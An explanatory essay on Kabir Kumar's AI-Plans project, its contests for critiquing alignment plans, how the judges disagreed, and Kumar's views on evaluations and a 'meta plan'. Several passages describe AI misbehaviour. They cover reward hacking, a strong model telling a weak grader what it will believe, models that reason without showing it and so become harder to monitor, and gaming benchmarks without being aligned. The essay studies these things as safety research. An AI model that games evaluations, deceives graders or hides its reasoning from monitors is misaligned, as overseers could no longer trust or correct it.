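# Kabir Kumar on criticising alignment plans and on strategy in AI safety

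## Kabir Kumar, AI-Plans and the terms of the debate

Kabir Kumar is the founder of AI-Plans, a website that collects proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence safe, along with criticisms of each one. Since 2023 Kumar has also run contests, research events and research teams under the same name, and has argued in public about which safety work helps, which does harm, and how funders tell the difference. Like many people in the field of AI safety, Kumar thinks that a sufficiently capable system could kill or disempower everyone if its makers get its goals wrong.

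Kumar came to the field from outside research. In *AI-Plans.com*, the post that introduced the site on the forum LessWrong, they gave their background as DevOps, the work of deploying software and keeping it running. On Manifund, a site where donors fund small charitable projects, they also list administration and marketing. Writing on LessWrong as Iknownothing, they said they have no STEM degree or equivalent. In Manifund's *AI-Plans.com Critique-a-Thon $500 Prize Fund Proposal*, they said they had earlier helped a start-up grow from door-to-door selling to three branches and thousands of customers. AI Plans' *Advisors*, a staff page for a later research programme, lists Kumar as a co-founder who leads the organisation's research teams. Their background outside research partly explains why they return so often to whether an outsider can understand a plan at all.

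The writing is spread across several sites. Kumar posted on LessWrong first as Iknownothing and later under Kumar's own name. The early posts include summaries of the AI-Plans site and a "Simple alignment plan that maybe works". AI-Plans advertises events on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, in posts such as *Join the AI Alignment Evals Hackathon*, and publishes contest results in a Substack newsletter. The funding proposals are on Manifund.

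Most of the later material consists of quick takes, short informal posts that LessWrong gathers on one page per author. In *Kabir Kumar's Shortform*, Kumar says one take was typed on a phone just after waking and is partly unfinished, and calls a draft course "highly incomplete". Such takes are good evidence of what Kumar thought that day, but weak evidence that Kumar was right. In one recruiting notice, Kumar credits AI-Plans with "several alignment breakthroughs" and lists them in a sentence, with no method or data. Kumar also revised some takes after being corrected. In *Has Tyler Cowen ever explicitly admitted to being wrong about anything?*, Kumar suspected that Cowen never had, then edited the take after a reader found a case.

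### The terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what people want and avoid what they do not want. If a company tells an AI agent to cut its storage bill and the agent does so by deleting the only backups, the agent is capable enough but badly aligned. Kumar once tried out a stricter definition of alignment as a robust and scalable method for making a model do one set of things as much as it can and not do another set, where people can freely change both sets. A reader replied that the freedom to change a system's goals is already called corrigibility. The reader thought corrigibility was a good target, but that the larger job was getting a system to adopt any target at all, and that someone would still have to settle which human would control the result.

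An alignment plan is a paper, post or company document that proposes a way to achieve alignment or part of it. AI-Plans uses the term broadly. *Review of Alignment Plan Critiques*, which reports on a contest the site held in December 2023, includes a critique of a paper in which a smaller "teacher" model labels the training data for a larger "student". The aim is to save human labour while still capturing what people value reasonably well. Many researchers would call that a technique that someone might build a plan around, rather than a plan in itself.

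Companies use post-training to shape how a language model behaves after it has learned to predict text. The best-known method is learning from human feedback, in which people read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developers use many such pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They tune it so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a much higher score for A means a person is almost certain to prefer it. The developers then adjust the language model until it tends to produce high-scoring answers. Kumar gave an example of the kind of pair being sought in public datasets. A user thinks they may have run someone over, and the preferred answer tells them to call the police, while the rejected one tells them to hide the body.

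This procedure rewards answers that raters like, which leaves open whether the model now holds the values behind them. An evaluation, or eval, is a test meant to measure a property of a model. Capability evaluations, such as the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, measure what a model can do. Alignment evaluations are meant to measure what it values or prefers. The older HHH benchmark, for instance, uses a fixed set of questions to check whether a model favours helpful, honest and harmless answers.

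Red-teaming is trying to make a system or a test fail in order to find its weaknesses. In the founding post, Kumar wanted a tester to break the points system that would soon rank plans on the site, and already had one attack in mind, in which a ring of users upvote each other's criticisms regardless of quality. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without having the quality it was meant to measure. A language model does the same when it learns to give confident wrong answers because raters prefer them to hesitant right ones.

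Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research into what goals and agency are, done to help with alignment. Much of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, where Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski wrote the *Embedded Agency* essays. Textbook decision theory treats an agent as separate from the world it acts on, like a person playing a video game. But a real machine is part of its world, is far smaller than it, and may alter the hardware it runs on. The textbook mathematics doesn't settle what it would mean for such a machine to keep a goal.

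### The 2022 challenge and the companies' plans

The argument about publishing and criticising plans is older than AI-Plans. In August 2022 OpenAI published "Our approach to alignment research", a post on how it meant to align its systems. Around the start of December, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote up a response in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to broadcast the response, and Nate Soares, who ran the institute, helped edit it. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's approach, which they summarised as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. But they praised the company for having a plan and publishing it, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. They said a company could leave the sensitive parts vague, and its plan could branch wherever it expected to learn something later.

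They argued that a written plan is useful even if events don't follow it. Writing one makes a company put its crucial assumptions in one place, where its staff can notice that two of them conflict or that new evidence has overturned one. It also gives outsiders something to debate, and companies might even compete to have the most sensible plan. Yudkowsky had the impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan at all. Soares guessed, more mildly, that individuals there had plans, or parts of plans, that their organisations had never agreed on.

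The other half of the challenge was for readers. Yudkowsky and Soares were thinking of writing down their own objections to OpenAI's plan, and they asked readers to give theirs before seeing what MIRI thought. They said they hoped to become superfluous. If only a handful of people can spot a fatal flaw in a plan, the field depends on those people being available and paying attention.

One reader spent about two hours looking for unstated assumptions in OpenAI's post and produced a good example of a useful critique. One assumption was that, in trial and error, a failure would give a clear warning before it did lasting damage. Another was that OpenAI could hold back each new version of a model until the previous version had been used to align it, and the reader asked what procedure allowed for that. OpenAI had conceded that the least capable model able to help with alignment might already be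 too dangerous. The reader repeatedly objected that OpenAI had no way of noticing when an assumption failed, and wanted the company to state its assumptions, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and bind itself to change course if they did. Someone replying from OpenAI's side welcomed more critiques.

When someone asked for MIRI's own plan, a staff member replied that MIRI had none for solving alignment at the time. It was looking for ideas with "even a tiny scrap of hope" and making sure they got funded. The lack of a plan was less awkward than it sounds, because MIRI was not building advanced AI, but it does show how few plans there were to criticise.

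A commenter on the EA Forum thought Bensinger should have shown the companies a draft, both as a courtesy and to check its accuracy. The commenter said the companies might have done a lot of strategic thinking without having a document to point to, in which case the post was misleading. Bensinger answered that requiring writers to clear drafts with the organisations they discuss would scare off people with less standing than MIRI's staff. The commenter was not persuaded, and replied that loose criticism from people whom readers already take seriously can silence those who disagree. I don't think either side clearly won, and both arguments apply to a public site of critiques. Most of its contributors cannot check what a company thinks in private, and a clearance rule would put them off.

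Companies have published a good deal since then, though seldom as a single plan. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic's public alignment agenda as a series of separate documents, including a list of research directions, a checklist, and a proposal for "bumpers", layered checks meant to catch a misaligned model early. The same entry names thirteen safety teams. For Google DeepMind, the review lists an overview, "Taking a responsible path to AGI", among papers on much narrower problems. The idea that Yudkowsky and Soares disliked, aligning weaker models first and using them to reach an aligned superintelligence, has since become common. A reader who commented on one of Kumar's quick takes said that every AI company with an alignment team now plans to do this.

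In May 2026, Daniel Tan suggested in *Writing* that AI companies probably also have a body of alignment science they can never publish because it is too close to commercial secrets about post-training. Tan thought this might be why a recent Anthropic post on shaping the motivations of its model Claude had so little detail. This is a guess, but if it is right, outside critics can see only part of each plan and are missing the part that would show how the model acquires its values.

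### AI-Plans up to early 2024

Kumar's founding post does not mention the 2022 challenge, but the site made permanent the second half of that challenge, the call for readers to criticise, and extended it from one company's plan to everyone's. *AI-Plans.com* starts from the simpler complaint that plans were scattered, and a newcomer could not find out what the current plan for making AI safe was or what was wrong with it. Kumar was adding about five plans a day and expected to complete the collection within a week, add a scoring system for criticisms about fifteen days later, and introduce monthly cash prizes in about two months.

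The collection grew quickly. By the first Critique-a-Thon, a contest in writing critiques that opened on 1 August 2023, the site had over 100 plans. A funding request that AI-Plans posted on Manifund after its second contest gives over 180 plans, but its Manifund project page for January 2024 gives 100+ plans and 150+ critiques. Either someone had removed plans from the list or "100+" was an old minimum that nobody had updated. With 100 plans, 150 critiques would average one and a half per plan; with 180, some plans must have had none, unless the critique count was also out of date. Descriptions of the software are also inconsistent, with a beta launched by August but an alpha still live in January.

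Kumar began with one developer, Connor, and hoped to raise money to pay him. By January 2024 the project page listed four co-founders: Kumar as director and writer, Nathan on quality and project management, and Koi and Marvel as developers. Six developers had joined by then, and AI-Plans said a lack of talent was no longer holding the site back. Its advisers included Peter Park, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, and Linda Linsefors, a co-founder of the training programme AI Safety Camp.

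AI-Plans did all this with very little money. Its first outside funding was the $500 prize fund for the August contest, which it credits to a group called AI Safety Strategy. The Manifund proposal split the fund into prizes of $200, $125 and $75, with $50 for each of two honourable mentions. A private donor then gave £4,000 (about $5,000), of which $2,000 went into prizes for the next two contests and the rest into building the site. AI-Plans also asked for $10,000, mostly to pay developers and the team. Its main project raised $5,370 on Manifund, in donations of $5,000 and $370 listed on Kumar's profile there. The January page describes the private gift as already spent, so outside support by then seems to have totalled a little under $11,000, less than many single research grants.

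Greg Colbourn, commenting on the Manifund page, backed AI-Plans because he found it useful for showing that there are "basically no viable AI Alignment plans" if advanced AI arrives soon. That lack of plans was his reason for favouring a moratorium. AI-Plans, however, promised on its project page to speed up alignment research. A public list of flawed plans can serve either purpose, and in early 2024 AI-Plans had not had to choose between them.

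AI-Plans later ran hackathons on testing AI models, a research programme that Kumar's team announced in *Directly Try Solving Alignment for 5 weeks*, and courses to help company lawyers sue AI developers.

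## Why Kumar wants plans criticised in one place, and how a contest tested the idea

Kumar wanted the site to gather scattered plans and show each one beside the criticisms people had made of it, so that readers could see which faults came up most often and which kinds of plan had the fewest. Judging a whole plan is hard and can go wrong in many ways, but judging a single criticism might be easier. The site could therefore rank plans by adding up the scores that users gave to each plan's criticisms.

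Kumar made the claim about judging criticisms tentatively, but the ranking depends on it. The claim has some merit, because a criticism usually makes one claim, for instance that a training method only works if human raters can spot a lie, and a reader can check that without deciding whether the whole plan would succeed. But a true criticism can be trivial. To know how many points it deserves, a voter needs to know how much of the plan depends on the part being criticised, which requires understanding the whole plan.

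Kumar hoped people would also use the list to push for regulation against the worst plans. In *Even briefer summary of ai-plans.com*, the team expected newcomers to look up which companies had the least problematic plans, and asked who would want to work for the company at the bottom. The team also thought a monthly prize for the top plan would help show how hard alignment is, because nobody would have produced a less flawed plan despite the money on offer. That argument is weak, because some plan would always be at the top and collect the prize, and a small prize would not tempt many people who could do better.

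### How the site would rank plans

In the first design, users voted criticisms up or down. They could not vote on their own criticisms, or directly on a plan. Votes counted for more when they came from people whose own criticisms had scored well, and the plan with the fewest criticism points went to the top. An author who could answer a criticism would quote that criticism in a new version of the plan, and the site would carry all the unanswered criticisms over to the new version.

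To illustrate the flaw with invented numbers, suppose plan A is well known and has five criticisms worth a total of 34 points, while plan B has two worth a total of 10. Someone posted plan C last night, and it has 0 points. The site would rank C first, B second and A last, even though nobody has opened C.

The team saw that new plans needed readers. In the founding post, each plan had a "bounty" that fell as its criticism points rose, and whoever wrote the plan with the highest bounty would win a monthly prize. Taken literally, this rule gave an unread plan an infinite bounty. The *Even briefer summary* instead started new plans at a bounty of 0 and gave critics the most points for criticising low-bounty plans, which gave them a reason to open unread ones. But if the rest of the formula stayed the same, heavily criticised plans would also have low bounties, and critics could score just as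 well by adding more criticism to those.

By the time Kumar replied to comments on the founding post, AI-Plans had switched to ranking plans by total strengths minus total vulnerabilities. Suppose readers give plan A 50 points for its strengths and plan B 4. A now scores 16, C still scores 0 and B scores −6. C, which nobody has read, drops to second but still beats any plan whose faults outweigh its strengths. Totals also grow with readership. If twice as many people read A and hold the same opinions of it, its score doubles to 32.

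Kumar later described a bias that would also affect this scheme. In one of the quick takes gathered under *Has Tyler Cowen ever explicitly admitted to being wrong about anything?*, Kumar argued that on LessWrong it is easier to add something new by disagreeing with a post than by agreeing, so plainly good posts attract strawman critiques or almost no comments. One reader checked their own 10 to 20 top-voted comments and found that more than half didn't meaningfully disagree with the post, so the bias may be weaker than Kumar thought. If the bias exists, a good plan on AI-Plans would collect vulnerabilities more easily than strengths.

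Kumar proposed detecting rings of users who upvote each other by measuring how closely the votes of each pair of users matched. If the correlation was nearly perfect, the site could investigate the pair or automatically discount their votes on each other. Kumar expected this to be complicated to code. It would also flag some honest users, because two good critics who admire each other's work vote in much the same pattern as two cheats.

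### Ruby's objections

Ruby, who helps run LessWrong, thought the idea was cool and wanted it to succeed, but expected several problems. Voting only brings the best criticisms to the top if the voters have good judgement, and a new site has to attract those voters before it has anything to offer them. The team's partial answer, in the *Even briefer summary*, was to let researchers link their accounts on sites such as the AI Alignment Forum and start with a slightly heavier vote. Ruby also predicted that many authors would find the criticisms annoying and beside the point, and would not want to be ranked.

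A harder problem was that critics might lack the context to judge a plan. Ruby had heard from at least one person that nobody properly understood a plan by the researcher Paul Christiano without spending many hours talking to him. Even the 200-page document on "eliciting latent knowledge", about getting a model to report what it knows, might not have conveyed all the ideas behind it. If so, the people who can criticise a plan well are mostly those already working close to it, while a public site mostly reaches everyone else. In Ruby's version of such a site, authors would list what readers needed to know before commenting, and the list might be long.

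Ruby also doubted that "plan" and "criticism" were the right categories. Much research investigates one topic that might be useful in somebody's larger plan. If a critic says that such work assumes X and that X may be false, it makes sense to find out whether X is true, but the site's format pushed authors to revise the plan until it no longer needed X. Ruby suggested testing the format by trying to fit a set of published dialogues with MIRI researchers into it.

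Kumar replied that missing context was itself a vulnerability. He thought anyone serious about solving the problem should make clear what their plan is, which problems it addresses and how, and that it was "silly" not to. A critic on AI-Plans could point out the gap and the author could fix it. This is a fair standard for a company that asks the public to trust its plan. It works less well for unfinished research, because unclear writing is weak evidence that an idea is bad, and a site that deducts points for it may rank a bad plan above a good one because the bad one is clearer. Kumar's reply did not answer the objection about categories.

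### Plain language

Kumar has made the same demand of the whole field. In a later quick take, they argued that researchers should get rewards for plain language because other people can understand and criticise it faster. Kumar worried that labelling something vague feels like progress but leaves it just as vague. They have also asked for better names in formal mathematics, and set out to write an explanation of the alignment problem that anyone could read in under an hour.

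Kumar's angriest complaint is about agent foundations. They asked why nobody explaining it tries to be plain, precise and professional, and why everyone uses analogies instead of saying what they mean. Kumar thought this made the research look unserious, or the writers look as if they didn't understand it or couldn't be bothered. Kumar blamed funding by donation, which they thought rewards work for sounding impressive. A reader pointed to what they took to be the main original explanation and called it plain, unambiguous and professional, but Kumar thought it was largely persuasion and storytelling. Someone else suggested asking an AI to rewrite it.

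Some people in the field would accept part of this. The explainer *Agent foundations* begins by admitting that its ideas "are not well-communicated" and asks readers for help in understanding them. A reader of one such explainer thanked the writer for trying but still came away "deeply unsatisfied". But the analogies have a less damning explanation than the ones Kumar offered. Researchers in agent foundations are still looking for exact definitions of things like goals and agency, so a writer introducing the subject often has no finished definition to give.

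Kumar's own organisation also fell short of the standard. In a recruiting notice, they wrote that AI-Plans communicated its work "absolutely terribly" and that none of its results were obvious from its website.

### The Critique-a-Thons

AI-Plans grew out of an idea for a hackathon to disprove alignment plans, and the Critique-a-Thons were close to that. In the first, in August 2023, entrants spent two days listing common vulnerabilities and then submitted more than 40 critiques. Eleven reached the final round, and Kumar then advertised on LessWrong for more judges, an early case of the difficulty Ruby described in finding good voters.

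In September the entrants made a matching list of strengths. Each entrant then picked a few plans and assigned up to five strengths or vulnerabilities to each one, with evidence from the text and their confidence as a percentage. Next they worked in pairs, with one partner arguing that a point was true and the other that it was false. They swapped sides the next day, and at the end they wrote up their conclusions.

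AI-Plans kept the paired debates for the December contest. The announcement, *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans*, explains that swapping sides helps the less knowledgeable debater, who can reuse the opponent's best arguments and see how the opponent answers them. AI-Plans also offered a prize for adding the most critiques, excluding any that users had voted below zero. A past entrant commented that the prizes were easy to win because few people had taken part before, and that the site was still too rough to give outsiders a quick check on a plan. The entrant was still optimistic, but had helped AI-Plans and admitted to being biased.

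The five judges of the December entries were Nate Soares of MIRI, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind, Peter Park of MIT, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French organisation EffiSciences, and an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab. They scored the critiques without seeing the entrants' names. Most gave separate marks out of ten for accuracy and communication, but Soares usually gave a single rating. Not every judge scored every entry.

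### What the judges disagreed about

Two entries dealt with OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, in which a small model labels training data for a larger one. Momom2 and AIPanic, who wrote the higher-placed entry, called the results preliminary and warned readers not to take them as a solution to alignment. They praised the experiments as a way to discard weak ideas, but objected to the benchmarks, especially chess, and suspected that test material had leaked into the training data. Ramana Kumar gave their critique 9 for accuracy and Segerie gave it 7. The anonymous judge gave it 4 and thought it far too pessimistic, because the large model had not simply copied the small one's mistakes.

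Soares gave it a 2. He thought the critics were wrong about chess, but his main objection was that the critique was superficial. He wanted to know which of the hard problems the method might help with, and how it related to "notkilleveryoneism", slang for stopping AI from killing everyone.

The other entry, by Tetraspace, focused on one of those problems, which arises when a weak model grades a stronger one. A strong model that answers honestly and one that says whatever the grader will believe differ only on questions the grader can't check, so training on the questions it can check cannot favour the honest one. Soares gave this critique 3, one more than its rival. Segerie gave it 4.5 for accuracy but said it was not clearly written. The anonymous judge gave it 2, saying it relied on the wrong concepts.

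The widest gap in scores was over a critique of "Provably safe systems", a paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. The entrant, Alvin, argued that a proof about an AI system only holds in the real world if its assumptions do. Alvin's example was Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing the memory next to it. A proof about the software alone would miss this. Segerie gave the critique 8.5 for accuracy and Soares gave it 0. Park declined to score it because Tegmark was his mentor. Soares thought it was the wrong criticism, because he doubts that any provable statement about a capable AI would show it to be safe. In his comment, he did not dispute Rowhammer or the point that a proof's assumptions can fail on real machines.

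So the judges were partly applying different standards. Soares scored critiques largely on whether they dealt with extinction, but six of the eight works under review each covered only one training method, incentive scheme or simulation. Momom2 and AIPanic, writing about Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, said it was not constructive to interpret such incremental results from an alignment perspective. Soares wanted them to do that, and gave their critique another 2. Ruby's point about categories applies here too. If people classify a technique as a plan, critics and judges can reasonably disagree about what it was supposed to achieve.

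Some of the judges' disagreement was about facts, even over the winning entry, Lorenzo Venieri's critique of a DeepMind paper on learning from human preferences. DeepMind's method trains the language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Venieri thought this might reduce reward hacking, but pointed out that the preferences would be harder to inspect because they would be stored throughout the language model. Ramana Kumar gave the critique 9 for accuracy. The anonymous judge gave it 5, saying it had useful information but also several false or ungrounded claims.

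Second place went to NicholasKees and Janus for a critique of their own proposal, "Cyborgism". Ruby had said that the people closest to the work are best placed to criticise it, and as its authors they were the closest.

AI-Plans ranked the entries by the mean of all the marks each critique received. Momom2 and AIPanic's critique received 44 points over seven marks, a mean of 6.286. Because Soares gave one mark where others gave two, his opinion counted half as much as theirs. If each judge counts equally, the mean falls to 5.75. The table shows the scores of the leading critiques, and of the critique of "Provably safe systems", recalculated in this way and also without Soares's marks.

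| Critique | Published mean | Each judge counts equally | Without Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venieri on human preferences (1st) | 7.5 | 7.25 | 7.81 |
| NicholasKees and Janus on Cyborgism (2nd) | 6.9 | 6.58 | 7.38 |
| Alvin, second critique of path-specific objectives | 6.7 | 5.92 | 7.88 |
| Alvin, first critique of path-specific objectives | 6.4 | 5.67 | 7.50 |
| Momom2 and AIPanic on weak-to-strong (3rd) | 6.29 | 5.75 | 7.00 |
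| Venieri on Constitutional AI (no rating from Soares) | 6.13 | 6.13 | 6.13 |
| Alvin on "Provably safe systems" | 5.5 | 4.13 | 8.25 |

Two of Alvin's critiques, both of a paper on how to stop an AI from having an incentive to change certain things, have higher published mean scores than the third-placed entry but won nothing. Averaging each entrant's critiques doesn't explain this, since Alvin still ranks ahead of Momom2 and AIPanic. Without Soares's marks, the critique he gave 0 would come first, based only on Segerie's marks.

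These numbers seem to count against Kumar's idea that criticisms are easier to judge, but the judges seem to have agreed more about the order of the critiques. In 12 cases, two judges scored the same two critiques of a paper and neither judge rated them equally for accuracy, counting Soares's single rating as accuracy. In 10 of those cases, both judges gave the higher score to the same critique. Seven of the 10 come from one paper, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that judges who cannot agree on how many points a criticism deserves may still agree on which of two is better. The AI-Plans ranking needed the points, because it added them up and compared the totals of different plans.

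### Other ways of judging safety research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on how well experts agree about proposals themselves. Experienced safety researchers were asked to choose between pairs of research proposals. They first discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the labels they felt strongly about. On the remaining 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement at 77%, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement on a random set of proposals would probably be lower. A LessWrong reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that was too little for a considered opinion.

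The 10 out of 12 from the Critique-a-Thon is slightly higher than 77%, but there are too few cases for the difference to mean anything. Testing Kumar's premise would require giving the same judges both a set of plans and a set of criticisms of those plans, and seeing which they agreed on more. AI-Plans also had its entrants argue with each other before they wrote anything up, while Baig and colleagues had the judges argue with each other instead. If Segerie and Soares had discussed their marks, they might have realised that they were marking different things.

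AI models can't yet take over the job. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark because automating safety research would require models that can tell good ideas from bad ones. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers 60% of the time.

A new journal for alignment research plans to pay expert reviewers and credit them by name. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, say in *An Alignment Journal* that peer review is in short supply because reviewers get so little for doing it. They want to use language models for narrower jobs, such as flagging checkable errors and finding suitable reviewers. Each accepted paper will come with a guide, written by its reviewers, that explains who the paper is for, what it contributes and what its caveats are. Such a guide gives outsiders some of the context that Ruby thought a public list would lack, and nobody has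 to turn a criticism into points.

The journal will judge papers mainly on whether they are sound and whether they deepen understanding. Riedel and MacKinlay don't think an academic journal can reliably judge a paper's long-term effect on the world, so they leave out much of what Soares scored. Reviewers should therefore find it easier to agree, but readers won't learn from a favourable review whether the work brings anyone closer to safe AI. The editors also accept that the journal could fail, for instance by becoming a bottleneck where people chase status. AI-Plans has since tried to build its own peer review platform, and Kumar later read more than 120 plans.

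## What Kumar counts as progress on alignment

In mid-2025, while seeking money for a research fellowship, Kumar said they had read more than 120 alignment plans and that the vast majority did not even try to solve the hard part of alignment, by which Kumar means giving a model values that still hold in far more capable systems. The appeal did not list the plans or explain how Kumar sorted them, so nobody can check the count. It is probably about right, but partly because of what AI-Plans collects. Most of the works in the December 2023 contest covered a single technique or simulation, and people writing such papers rarely try to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.

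### What would a solution look like?

Kumar has tried several definitions of the alignment problem. One uses a set A of things to do and a set B of things to avoid, both of which can be changed freely. A reader objected that this only described a target. Kumar agreed that reaching the target was hard, but said they had only wanted a definition, and that rigid definitions are less ambiguous to test. That is a fair defence, because researchers need to know what success means before they can tell whether a method achieves it.

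In notes for a hackathon, Kumar wanted a model's preferences to be robust and faithful. Robust preferences survive attacks, manipulation and unlimited new versions of the model. The model holds faithful preferences as its own, rather than storing them as one more fact, like the number of cats in Paris. Robustness is in some tension with the two sets, because people can't freely change A and B if the preferences survive every attempt to alter them. If people can change the preferences, they last only as long as whoever controls the system wants. A designer could allow changes only from authorised people, but would then have to decide who those people are.

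Kumar also described the problem as a chain in which an AI builds a more capable AI, which builds another, and people need grounds for trusting the last one. A reader recognised this as the tiling agents problem, which in agent foundations is the question of how an agent could be confident that its successors will keep its goals. The chain helps explain why Kumar wondered whether the method had to be flawless, and so needed a mathematical proof. If each step independently has a 99% chance of preserving the original values, the chance that they survive 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

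Soares commented on "Provably safe systems" that no provable statement would show a capable AI to be safe, which counts against this hope. He gave no argument, but a proof about software shows only that a program meets a formal specification. For a sorting program, the specification is that the output has the same items as the input, in order. Nobody has a comparable specification for an AI that is "pointed at good things", and a better theorem prover wouldn't supply one.

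Kumar's hope therefore depends on agent foundations producing the statement to prove. When Kumar asked what a very good mathematician should do about the hard part, one person suggested reading MIRI's work and looking for results from the mathematician's own field that might apply. Another thought maths probably wouldn't help much directly because nobody yet understands what determines the goals a mind ends up with in the long run, which is close to Soares's difficulty.

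### Kumar's tests for an evaluation

Without a proof, researchers have to rely on evaluations, and Kumar thinks most of them are bad. Kumar wants each evaluation to measure one specific thing. They compare evaluation to searching through noise, where a narrower target produces fewer false positives. A "harmlessness" score, for example, might rise because a model refuses more requests, knows more law or writes more politely. Kumar would keep splitting such a score into parts to make each result easier to interpret, but somebody would still have to decide which parts together amount to good values.

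Kumar also looks at what data about the model the evaluation uses, and ranks four kinds from least to most useful:

- Outputs are the text that the model produces.
- Logits are the raw scores that it gives to every possible next word or word fragment.
- Activations are the numbers that the network computes on the way from a particular input to those scores.
- Weights are the numbers set during training, which stay the same whatever the input.

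Suppose two models are asked what a driver who may have hit someone should do, and the only possible answers are to call the police or to hide the body, each treated as a single word. Both models answer that the driver should call the police. If the first model's logit for that answer is 5 higher than its logit for the other, it gives the good answer a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−5)), which is over 99%. If the difference is only 0.1 in the second model, the probability is about 52%. Someone who sees only each model's top answer can't tell the models apart.

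The ranking makes sense in terms of information, since the weights and the input together determine the activations and the logits. Kumar says the data also get harder to measure in the same order, but he thinks serious evaluators would solve that by trying harder.

Finally, Kumar asks whether anyone has tried to break the evaluation, and tries to think of a better attack in fifteen seconds. In the more familiar kind of red-teaming, testers attack a model's safeguards, but Kumar wants them to attack the evaluation itself. Kumar said that only one group outside their own circle was doing this.

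Many alignment evaluations are fixed datasets, which Kumar considers inherently limited. Working out which preferences a model should have may be a large part of the problem, so testers will need to keep revising what they measure. A model may also know the right answers without caring about them, though any test that looks only at answers has this weakness. Kumar found cruder faults when searching for data to train on. In one dataset that AI-Plans had used, many of the preferred and rejected answers were almost identical, and another, with "preferences" in its name, consisted of coding, maths and general knowledge. Those faults come from careless work and would be just as bad in a dataset that changed. Fixed questions also let testers compare this year's model with last year's without running the old one again, an advantage Kumar doesn't mention.

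### Evidence from 2026

Recent evidence supports Kumar's low opinion of outputs. Developers often have one AI monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

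In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of these properties were weakening faster than they had expected. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic has the same worry. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Like Kumar, Lindsey therefore wants better ways to inspect activations directly.

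Kumar seems right about where evaluators should look, but the same update gives little support to the idea that they only need to try harder. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how a model's mechanisms produce its behaviour. Lindsey says the team has moved over the past year towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 18 months, and that the techniques for inspecting activations still need improving and evaluating. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, which Neel Nanda and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

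### The meta plan

Kumar's own proposal, which they call a meta plan, has three stages. In the first, people look for ways to make a model score well on alignment evaluations without being aligned. They keep the evaluations that survive, try to break those too, and use what they learn to build stronger ones. AI-Plans would also host events to teach others how to do this.

The second stage uses the surviving evaluations to compare post-training methods. Kumar had complained that researchers mostly compare finished models, which differ in so many ways that nobody can tell why one scores higher than another. AI-Plans therefore began making versions of Qwen, a family of openly available Chinese models, that differ only in the post-training method. Kumar hoped this would eventually give the field a "progress bar", with a graph showing which companies were really improving.

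In the third stage, theory, researchers try to explain why some methods worked better than others, and then predict which new methods will do well or badly. Kumar would rank their theories by how few assumptions they make, how well they predict the results, and how they fare in peer review. Kumar later added that it matters more whether the assumptions can be tested than how simple they are. The final goal is a proof with minimal assumptions, written clearly enough for many people to criticise.

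An invented comparison shows what the second stage adds. Company X's model scores 82 on a test of honesty and company Y's scores 70. The companies used different training data, model sizes and post-training methods, any of which could explain the 12-point gap. Kumar sketched a toy preference called RedPref, in which a model should favour red things, such as apples over oranges or red bricks over wood. Suppose a team trains two copies of one Qwen model on the same pairs of RedPref answers, the first with method P and the second with method Q. Before training, the model picks the red option in 50% of 200 new questions. Afterwards, the first copy picks it in 90% and the second in 74%. Only the method differed, so the 16-point gap comes from the method or from chance, and the team can rule out chance by repeating the training several times.

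Then someone attacks the test because every question offered two named options, just like the training data. The attacker instead asks each copy to plan a party and counts the red decorations. The copy trained with P chooses red no more often than the original model did, while the copy trained with Q still chooses it often. Training with P had worked only for one kind of question. Without the attack, the team would have picked the worse method, which is why Kumar puts the evaluations first. Even the improved test doesn't show whether Q would still work better than P on a larger model, or with a preference that conflicts with what the model has already learned.

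It is easy to see whether a decoration is red, but Kumar admits that nobody has settled what counts as red-teaming an evaluation of real values, partly because most evaluations don't define what they measure. When they drafted judging criteria for a hackathon, they wanted judges to decide whether an entrant had gamed a benchmark or had "somehow done alignment". To tell the difference, judges would already need a way to recognise alignment, which the benchmark was supposed to provide.

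### Objections to the meta plan

One reader thought the meta plan was in some ways better than the AI companies' much longer ones, because the companies put too little effort into theory and into breaking their own evaluations. But the reader doubted that anything like current methods could produce a robust evaluation. A superintelligence would be better than people at finding loopholes, so it would prove little if top researchers failed to find one.

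Kumar agreed, and said the plan was "ultimately just a tool" for getting useful theory done faster. This is a large concession, because if the evaluations can't certify a superintelligence, the plan depends on the proof at the end, and Soares's objection applies to that proof. Experiments on small models may suggest a good theory, but they can't confirm that it holds for a system nobody has built.

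The reader also complained that Kumar had ignored companies' plan to align weaker AI and have it align stronger AI. Kumar dismissed the plan with an expletive. The reader disliked it too, but thought that anyone proposing an alternative should explain what is wrong with the standard plan.

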